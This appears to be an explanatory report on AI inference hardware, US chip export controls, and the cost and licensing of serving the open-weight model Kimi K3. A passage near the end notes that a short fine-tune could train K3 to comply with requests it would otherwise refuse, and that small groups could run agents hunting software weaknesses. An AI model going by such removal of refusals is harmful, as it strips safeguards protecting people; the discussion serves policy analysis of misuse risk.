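# Compute scarcity, chip export controls and who can run frontier AI models

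## What it takes to run a frontier model, and how the United States controls the chips

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. To run the model, an operator loads the file onto accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, which carry out billions of calculations for every word of output. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government license to send the most powerful accelerators to China, and it later extended the requirement to dozens of other countries.

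Running a model requires its weights, enough accelerators, and permission to use them, and organizations often have some of these without the others. A university can download an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone copy the weights, but may not own hardware large enough to load it. A cloud company can have entire halls of accelerators but no copy of the models its rivals keep private. A Chinese developer with money and its own model may still need an American license to buy the chips. Serving a million people at an affordable price also takes far more hardware than answering one person's questions.

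### How a model produces text

Inference, or serving, means running a trained model. The model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and it handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the prompt. Because all of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, the accelerator can process thousands of them in parallel, and the main limit is the speed of its arithmetic. During decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The accelerator has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token. The arithmetic takes far less time than the fetching, so the speed of decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver.

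The best accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, but memory has still improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, over two decades of Nvidia's data-center chips, the rate of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. These are peak figures from specifications, and real workloads run below them, but newer chips tend to have more arithmetic capacity sitting idle during decode than older ones did.

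Memory has to hold the KV cache as well as the weights. This cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token so far, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Each open request has its own cache, which in the standard design grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Three formulas for sizing a machine

Whether the weights fit at all is a matter of multiplication:

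memory for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, or *W = P × b ÷ 8*

A parameter is one weight, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which Dugan (2026) calculates as 1.4 terabytes in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, a tutorial for the cloud company DigitalOcean.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Most developers train in 16 bits, and a finished model usually gets somewhat worse when an operator rounds it down to 4. A developer can avoid much of that loss by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work well with coarse numbers. Dugan points out that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can store 4-bit weights but have to expand them before calculating, so the operator saves memory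 without getting the faster 4-bit arithmetic of newer chips.

Whatever the weights leave free is available for users:

memory for requests = total HBM − weights − overhead, or *R = N × H − W − O*

*N* is the number of accelerators, *H* the memory on each, and *O* the space for software and temporary results. Dividing *R* by the KV cache of a typical request gives the number of requests the machine can hold open at once. Long documents cost more to serve because they leave room for fewer requests. In the standard design, a conversation ten times as long needs about ten times the cache, so it takes the space of about ten short ones.

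The third formula gives the fastest speed at which a single request can decode:

decode ceiling = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token, or *S = B ÷ (A × b ÷ 8)*

*B* is the combined bandwidth of the accelerators, and *A* is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. Most frontier open-weight models use a mixture of experts, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. All the experts must stay in memory because the next token may go to any of them. The operator therefore has to buy enough memory for the total number of parameters, although the much smaller active number determines how fast a single request can run. Actual speeds fall below the ceiling because the accelerators also have to read the KV cache and exchange results with one another.

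A hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of which are active for any one token. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 200 gigabytes. The operator runs it on four accelerators, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. After the weights and 20 gigabytes of overhead, 100 of the 320 gigabytes remain for requests. If the KV cache of a typical request takes up 0.2 gigabytes, the machine can hold 500 requests at once. Each token requires reading 10 gigabytes of active weights, and the four accelerators together can read 8,000 gigabytes per second, so a single user can get at most 800 tokens per second. At 16 bits, the weights would take up 800 gigabytes and would not fit.

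### Why a crowd of users makes each token cheaper

Operators almost never run a machine like that for one person. They use batching, which means processing many requests together so that the accelerator fetches a weight once and applies it to every request that needs it. In the invented example, a batch of 500 requests would use practically every expert. Each step would read all 200 gigabytes of weights and 100 gigabytes of caches in 37.5 milliseconds and produce 500 tokens, or about 13,300 tokens per second in total. Each user would get around 27 tokens per second, still much faster than anyone reads, and the machine would produce roughly seventeen times as much text as it would for a lone user, for about the same hourly rent.

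An operator with only a handful of users gets very little of this gain. If five requests are routed to experts at random, they mostly go to different ones, so the accelerators have to read about 45 gigabytes of weights per step instead of 10 for a single request. Total output rises only from just under 800 tokens per second to about 870. The effect is weaker in real models because they have some layers that every token passes through. A mixture of experts is therefore much better value for an operator with many users than for one with few, who has to pay for all the memory but can spread each read of the weights over hardly any requests.

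Small operators may also have to rent more chips than they need. Engineers usually split each layer of a very large model across two, four or eight accelerators, because the layers divide evenly that way, and according to Dugan, cloud companies generally rent the newest chips singly or in eights. Someone whose model needs six therefore pays for eight, whether or not any requests come in. A large company with customers in every time zone keeps its batches full day and night. An outsider with the same weights can run the same model on a single rented server, but will pay far more per token unless many other people use that server too.

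### What a license requirement does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. Under a license requirement, a company must apply to BIS and wait for approval before it sends a listed item to a listed destination. This applies to exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. How restrictive the requirement is depends largely on its review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications to send advanced chips to China. In practice this is close to a ban, although officials can still approve individual licenses.

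Many of the chips never enter the United States on their way to a buyer, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, as the law-firm blog Cleary Trade Watch explains, an item made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. That covers nearly every advanced chip factory. In a related rule, BIS told companies to presume that any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying American tool. A controlled chip remains subject to the regulations even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

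The United States has controlled model weights much less strictly than chips. In January 2025 BIS added an export control entry for the weights of the largest closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The entry never applied to open-weight models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that included the entry, and it removed the entry in November 2026.

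### The reasons the government gave

BIS justified the 2022 rule on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military planning, and to run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare. It also raised a human-rights concern about the surveillance of citizens. Finally, it cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and defense industries, which makes it hard for a supplier to tell what a shipment is for.

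Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* traces the rule to a 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. Earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but Sullivan said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. A government that only wanted to keep American chips out of weapons laboratories might concentrate on supercomputers and known military buyers. The wider aim of keeping the largest possible lead requires restricting ordinary commercial customers as well, and the rule did so. A Chinese company that wanted accelerators for a shopping assistant needed the same license as a missile designer and was just as unlikely to get it.

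The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the controls more directly to AI models when it revised them a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China sought such chips both to develop and to deploy these models. Deploying a model means running it (inference), so the stated purpose of the controls has covered inference since at least 2023.

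The policy had critics from the start. In the public comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the general worry about unilateral controls and had tried to make these as focused as possible. Del Sozzo and colleagues grant that controls make computing power harder and more expensive for rivals to get in the short term, but see little evidence that the resulting gap will last. They cite Britain's failure to keep textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. The comparison is only suggestive, because a skilled emigrant could rebuild a spinning frame from memory, and nobody can do that with a leading-edge chip factory.

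### How the rules measure a chip

The October 2022 rule created classification number 3A090 to define which chips were powerful enough to control, and it is still the main entry for AI accelerators. The entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

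BIS introduced the rule quickly because, it later explained, a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips and leaving the processor essentially unchanged. It did this with the A800 and H800, export versions of the A100 and H100. The H800 kept the H100's full speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly built its well-known models on a few thousand H800s, using software designed to make up for the slower links.

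The October 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also gave the remaining measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formal definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way, so the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, as stated by Nvidia, already includes the doubling, and the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest score. It ignores the faster rates that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's later B200 at about 36,000 and the B300 at about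 54,000.

A threshold on TPP alone would invite manufacturers to split one large chip into several small ones. To prevent this, the 2023 rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters. A chip that meets the conditions in any one row of this table is under control:

| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
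|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Exporters could ship some controlled chips, including data-center chips in the 3A090.b range, under an exception that required them to notify BIS.

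The strongest data-center chip that a company would sensibly build for sale without a license has a TPP just under 2,400, about 15 percent of an H100's. Such a chip escapes control if its density is below 3.2, which means spreading the circuits over at least 750 square millimeters, a large but feasible size. At a TPP of 2,400, the permitted density drops to below 1.6 and the required area rises to more than 1,500 square millimeters, about two of the largest pieces of silicon that a factory can print. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how much tighter these limits were than the original rule. Under the 2022 criteria, the best chip in their dataset had 3.54 times the TPP of the best one that Nvidia could freely export. Under the criteria in force in 2025, which kept the 2023 thresholds, the ratio was 23.6.

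### What the measure leaves out

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance, the main limit on training and prefill, but not its memory, which limits decode. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which helps greatly in serving large models. Officials probably had training in mind at the time, since a legal summary on Mondaq (2023) describes the revised thresholds as a way to catch chips useful for training advanced AI.

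BIS did restrict memory in December 2024, when it added an entry for HBM, 3A090.c. According to Cleary Trade Watch, the entry covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a threshold that BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded. But the entry does not apply to HBM packaged with a processor. The rules therefore restrict memory that a Chinese chipmaker might buy for its own accelerators, but not the memory inside a finished Nvidia product. A chip can stay below the limits on arithmetic and still decode quickly, and Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, its later model for the Chinese market.

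### Which buyers need a license

The 2022 chip controls targeted China, and the 2023 rule extended them to three lists of countries. The most important is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) counts 22 countries in that group and another 24 in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS added because it feared chips would pass through them to prohibited buyers. License applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while those for the other countries faced a presumption of approval.

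The 2023 rule also applied based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so being located outside China did not exempt a Chinese company. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in a D:1 or D:4 country faced the same presumption of denial as its parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the list of destinations grew again in November 2026 to include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or preapproved parties.

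For years, the controls covered possessing a chip much more clearly than using one. BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the regulations did not cover the service itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice to show how far the remote-access rule of November 2026 departs from it.

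## Kimi K3: open weights that need a data center

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, launched its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 (July 17 in some reports) and ran short of chips within days. At first, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own apps and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. TechNode reported that requests in the first 48 hours pushed Moonshot's computing cluster close to its maximum capacity. The company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on July 19, according to Caixin Global's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026), and reserved its machines for existing subscribers. On July 27 it published the weights, as it had planned before the shortage. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted on launch day that Moonshot was promising them by that date.

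K3 was close to the best American models of the time. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. A successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and Moonshot promised to release its weights by November 4. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained K3 with about 3 trillion parameters, so the hardware calculations below apply to it with little change.

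### Fitting the model into memory

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to 16 of its 896 experts, plus two shared experts that process every token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take 1.4 terabytes, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The download is larger because the 4-bit format needs an extra scaling factor for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model, including the attention layers that relate each token to earlier ones, stay at 16 bits.

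Nvidia's standard server holds eight accelerators, and until the B300 no such server had enough memory:

| Eight accelerators | Memory on each | Total | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | does not fit |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | does not fit |
| B200 | up to 192 GB | 1,536 GB | does not fit |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |

The B200 server falls short by only 25 gigabytes, but it would need far more additional memory than that to store users' conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a free program for serving models, lists 16 B200s as the minimum and warns that K3 "can barely fit" on one server of B300s. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips, which each have as much memory as a B300, also work.

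The number of older chips an operator needs to run K3 depends on how the model can be split as well as on its size. Dugan divides the memory K3 needs by the memory on each chip and gets 19 H100s. But if engineers split every layer across all the chips, the number of chips must divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168. Hyperstack points out that only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do. With 16 H100s, each would have to hold about 98 gigabytes of weights in 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs 32. Engineers can also put different layers on different servers, but the setup of this kind that NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes for the H200 uses 32 chips too.

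The remaining 743 gigabytes on a B300 server have to hold the users' conversations. K3 needs relatively little memory for them because 69 of its 93 layers compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size, and only the other 24 keep a KV cache that grows with the text. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts that cache at about 27 kilobytes per token, or 27 gigabytes for a conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts.

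Dugan uses a lower figure, 15 gigabytes, and estimates that one server could hold about 40 such conversations at once. That estimate is far too high if the model is split in the usual way, with each of the eight accelerators keeping a complete copy of the cache. A million tokens then take up 216 gigabytes across the server, which has room for about 3.4 million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives almost the same capacity for a real B300 server, 3.25 million tokens, enough for three conversations of maximum length.

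SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, also replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on that server. The median prompt was 142,000 tokens. Total output stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions because the server began to discard cached text that it soon had to process again. LMSYS got past this limit by giving each accelerator a different part of the cache instead of a full copy. In its test, this raised the cache capacity of eight accelerators from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens and let them keep 48 coding sessions running.

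### How fast one person gets an answer

Each B300 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so eight of them can read 64,000 gigabytes per second, which gives this decode ceiling:

*S* = 64,000 ÷ (104 × 4 ÷ 8) = 64,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,230 tokens per second

This is too high, because not all of the active weights have 4 bits. LMSYS puts the attention layers at about 72 gigabytes, which at 16 bits is 36 billion parameters, and every token uses all of them. The other 68 billion active parameters add 34 gigabytes:

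*S* = 64,000 ÷ (72 + 34) ≈ 600 tokens per second

Real systems are much slower. Hyperstack cites vLLM's results for a single user as 111 tokens per second on eight of Nvidia's GB300s and 118 on sixteen. The GB300 combines the same generation of GPU with Nvidia's own central processor. Doubling the number of chips doubled the ceiling but raised the speed by only 6 percent, so something other than memory bandwidth must have been limiting it. According to LMSYS, the delay comes from the number of steps. Each token passes through 93 attention layers and 92 expert layers, and the accelerators repeatedly stop to combine their partial results. LMSYS's engineers increased the speed from 44 tokens per second to about 113, and the largest group of improvements came from combining the results faster.

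Speculative decoding helps more. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. vLLM reached 370 tokens per second this way, and LMSYS reached about 423.

Hyperstack's own test shows K3 running on chips that communicate slowly. It used 32 H100s of a type that reads memory at about 2 terabytes per second, giving them the same combined memory bandwidth as eight B300s. A single user got 5.8 tokens per second, about one-nineteenth of what vLLM measured on eight GB300s. The H100s were spread over four servers that exchanged data through ordinary Ethernet, and all 32 had to take part in every layer. They also had to expand the 4-bit weights before using them, and Hyperstack had not tuned the setup for speed.

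### Why Moonshot recommends 64 linked accelerators

According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends serving K3 on "supernodes" of 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them. Such a machine is far larger than the minimum for loading the model because of the number of experts.

Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, or one in 56. With 56 requests running at once, each expert therefore processes an average of one token at a time. If the tokens are distributed at random, some experts get several and others none, but the accelerators must still read the weights of nearly two-thirds of the experts to produce 56 tokens. For each expert to process an average of 64 tokens per read, the operator needs 64 × 56 = 3,584 requests at once. A single B300 server cannot hold that many, however short they are. According to LMSYS, K3's fixed state takes 54 megabytes per request on each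 of eight accelerators, so 3,584 requests would need 194 gigabytes on each one, and only 93 gigabytes are free.

An operator with 64 accelerators can put 14 experts from every layer on each one. If the weights divide evenly, each accelerator holds 24 gigabytes of them instead of 195 and has 264 gigabytes free. Together, the 64 have about 17 terabytes left for users, nearly 23 times as much as a single server with an eighth as many chips. Operators may lose some of this gain by copying the attention layers to every accelerator.

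The drawback is the amount of data that must move between accelerators. In each of the 92 expert layers, the system sends every token's data to 16 experts, which may sit on 16 different accelerators, and collects the results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) simulated 32 GPUs in conventional servers running K3 and three other Chinese models. Communication that the system could not overlap with calculation took up 90 to 96 percent of the average completion time. The simulation covered only the processing of artificial 4,096-token prompts, so the percentages do not describe a live service. Still, they fit with Hyperstack's slow result and explain why Moonshot wants the accelerators in one tightly linked machine, not merely in the same building.

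How well an operator can serve K3 thus depends largely on memory and the links between chips. The main measure in the US export rules, total processing performance, does not include memory or those links.

### What it costs, and when renting a server pays

Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, with a discount to $0.30 for input that repeats an earlier request. The cheapest suitable server that Dugan found at DigitalOcean, which sells both server rental and API access, has eight AMD MI350X accelerators. It costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. Dividing the monthly rent by the price of output gives the break-even point:

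27,800 ÷ 15 ≈ 1,850 million output tokens a month, or about 700 per second, day and night

Dugan assumes a heavy user uses 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750 through the API. It would take about 37 such users for the server to cost no more than the API. A single user would pay nearly 40 times as much for the server as for the API.

This calculation leaves out what the API charges for input, which makes up most of the bill for coding agents. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, and in theory 95 percent of the input could come from the cache. Such a turn would cost about 6.8 cents through the API, including less than one cent for output. The monthly rent would pay for about 406,000 of these turns, or one every six and a half seconds. They would produce only 180 million output tokens, a tenth of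 Dugan's break-even figure. A company with a few dozen busy agents could therefore save money with its own server if the server keeps their text in its cache. SemiAnalysis saw the share of input from the cache fall below 10 percent when a server had too many sessions.

Price cuts also move the break-even point. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the newer model's prices as $2 and $10. At those prices, Dugan's method puts the break-even point at 2,780 million output tokens a month.

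### Running it once and running it for a city

Anyone with a credit card can rent enough computing power to run Kimi K3 for an hour. Hyperstack rented its 32 H100s at $2 each per hour, a discount rate for capacity that the provider may take back at any time. It had a working model after about 52 minutes, most of which it spent downloading the weights, at a cost of $55. *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, an article in The Next Web, says that only a handful of companies can assemble the computing power needed to serve K3, which may be true of a public service with many users.

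Hyperstack's cluster generated 5.8 tokens per second, so its output cost about $3,000 per million tokens, roughly 200 times Moonshot's price. That is too expensive for a commercial service, but someone who wanted a single private answer of 2,000 tokens would wait about six minutes and pay around $6 on top of the $55.

If 20,000 people in a large city each ran a coding agent at the same time, the operator would need more than 3,300 accelerators, assuming that eight can handle 48 sessions, as in LMSYS's test. Renting them at the hourly rate Dugan found for AMD chips would cost nearly $12 million a month, and the operator would still have to find a provider with that many available.

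Kimi K3's hardware requirements limit large-scale misuse much more than small-scale misuse, which weakens the common argument that a model this large is fairly safe to release because few people own the hardware to misuse it. The requirements hardly limit a person who wants a few dangerous answers, or a small group that wants a few dozen agents to look for weaknesses in other people's software. If an AMD server performed as well as the Nvidia chips in LMSYS's test, the group could run 48 agents for about $900 a day. Someone who wanted to run tens of thousands of agents would need thousands of accelerators, and a cloud company would have good reason to question such a customer.

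Renting also leaves a trace, because the customer needs an account and a way to pay. The provider can shut the machine down, but a company that rents out a bare server does not normally see what the customer asks the model, whereas an API operator handles every request and can block some of them.

Modifying K3 takes more equipment than running it. LMSYS trained K3 for another twelve hours on 64 GB300s, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 43 to 77 percent. A similar run could train K3 to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. At the AMD rental rate, 64 accelerators would cost less than $4,000 for twelve hours. Anyone who needs only a smaller model can do without a data center.

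### Using other people's chips

Moonshot cannot keep up with demand for its model, and releasing the weights lets other companies serve the customers it cannot. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Chinese companies must still satisfy US licensing rules to buy the best American accelerators. Google and DigitalOcean do not face that obstacle for their American data centers, and Moonshot can send them the 1.56-terabyte model file without an American export license.

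Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, made this argument to Scientific American before the weights came out. Chan expected the release to let K3 run on computing capacity that other companies had already paid for, and so to spread much further than it could on Moonshot's own machines. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven hosts already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to model hosts. LMSYS thanked Google Cloud, DigitalOcean, Nebius and four other companies for serving the model with its software.

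Mint had given much the same explanation for why Chinese companies favored open releases a year earlier, after users complained that Moonshot's K2 model was painfully slow. It argued that chip shortages hurt Chinese companies more in serving models than in training them, and that outside hosts able to buy Nvidia chips could serve the models instead.

Chan acknowledges that a chip shortage cannot fully explain Moonshot's open releases. According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and geopolitics, Moonshot kept the weights of its first model private, attracted little interest, and then switched to open releases, so publicity was a motive from the start. Alibaba has also released strong open-weight models, despite owning a large cloud business, but it has tried keeping its most advanced model exclusively on its own cloud. That option makes much less sense for a company whose machines are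 already full. The shortage made Moonshot's policy more valuable, but probably did not create it.

That value seems to have grown since. In November, Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the United States restricted remote access, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026).

Outside hosts can serve software companies that want K3 through an API, but subscribers to the Kimi app still depend on whatever capacity Moonshot can find. Under an ordinary open license, the hosts would also keep all the money they earned from the model.

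### A license that asks the hosts to pay

Moonshot wrote the K3 license to get some of that money. Its K2 license had let anyone host the model and required only the largest businesses to display its name. The K3 license, which appears in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page, adds a condition for companies that sell "Model as a Service", meaning they give outsiders access to a language model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any twelve consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

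The threshold applies to the company's total revenue, not only what it earns from K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. The condition does not cover a company that uses K3 internally, builds it into a specific feature of its own product, only passes requests on to another host, or uses K3 through a host that Moonshot has certified.

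In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. According to The Next Web, the companies had not yet agreed on what data Moonshot could see or how to audit token counts. Auditing matters because the host would both count the tokens and pay Moonshot. The investment research site Sacra treats the 30 percent as an opening position, but reports that Moonshot has already signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms. By September 21, Amazon was offering K3 on Bedrock, its service for business customers. *亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on etnet, said that revenue sharing with foreign clouds had begun.

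The license may also have kept prices up. Hosts of an open-weight model can usually undercut its developer, but SemiAnalysis found that on July 30 no host on OpenRouter charged less for K3 than Moonshot's own $3 and $15. A host that owes Moonshot part of its revenue has less room to cut prices. But hardware costs could have had the same effect, and the hosts had been running K3 for only three days.

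The license restricts who can deploy K3, but mainly among large, law-abiding companies. Moonshot can refuse to sign with a big cloud provider or set terms for it, but has no such power over a host with $10 million in revenue or a bank that runs K3 for its own staff. The license requires users to obey the law but does not prohibit any specific uses. A downloaded copy works without Moonshot's cooperation, so a criminal who has one can ignore the license.

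The contracts may give more control to the US government than to Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, doubts that courts would let the government stop Americans from downloading and running open weights, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A signed agreement to share revenue is much easier to regulate. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions can prohibit Americans from doing business with a named company.

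Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse the company of acquiring chips illegally and of training on the outputs of other companies' models. Moonshot denies both accusations. If the government imposed sanctions, Amazon would probably have to end its agreement with Moonshot and stop selling access to K3. A company that had downloaded the weights for its own use would have a much better case for continuing to run them.

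## How soon frontier performance reaches cheap hardware

Frontier performance has quickly reached cheap hardware. Kimi K3 needs a data center in 2026, but a model with the same abilities may fit in one machine in 2027. If so, a shortage of accelerators or a refused export license would delay a buyer by only a year, and computing power would be a weak limit on who can use advanced AI. But cheap machines can serve only one or two users at a time, and the companies with the most accelerators have used the same advances to move further ahead.

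### The lag on a gaming card

In 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured the delay by comparing the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card. The newest card they considered, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost less than $2,500.

To find the largest model the card can run, they allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, about 7 gigabytes for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 gigabytes for software. That left room for about 40 billion parameters. They then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models over time and another to those of the frontier models, and calculated the average distance between the lines:

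| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74 percent.

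The practical delay is probably longer than six or seven months. Users on LM Arena put the small models a year behind, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to specific benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that open models in general trailed by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. The private tests may also measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

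The 8,000-token conversation is another generous assumption. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output. At that length, the cache would need about 16 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, the card would have room for only about 25 billion parameters, so EXAONE would not fit.

More recently, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. These include models like K3 that need a data center to run, so four months is the delay for someone who has one. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model of 2026, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was a few months behind the frontier,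 the total delay would be closer to two years than to one.

### What a 13-fold fall in prices measures

A given level of performance has become cheaper even faster than the hardware lag suggests. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

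The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 66 percent per quarter, and the rate slows to 32 percent after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Part of the fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than from a reduction in the computing needed.

A low price also does not mean that customers could run the model themselves. Luna is a closed model that runs on OpenAI's accelerators, and its price is low partly because many customers share that hardware. Customers can use it only as long as OpenAI is willing and legally able to sell access. The 13-fold figure is good evidence that frontier performance soon becomes affordable to rent, but weaker evidence that it soon fits on hardware a person can own.

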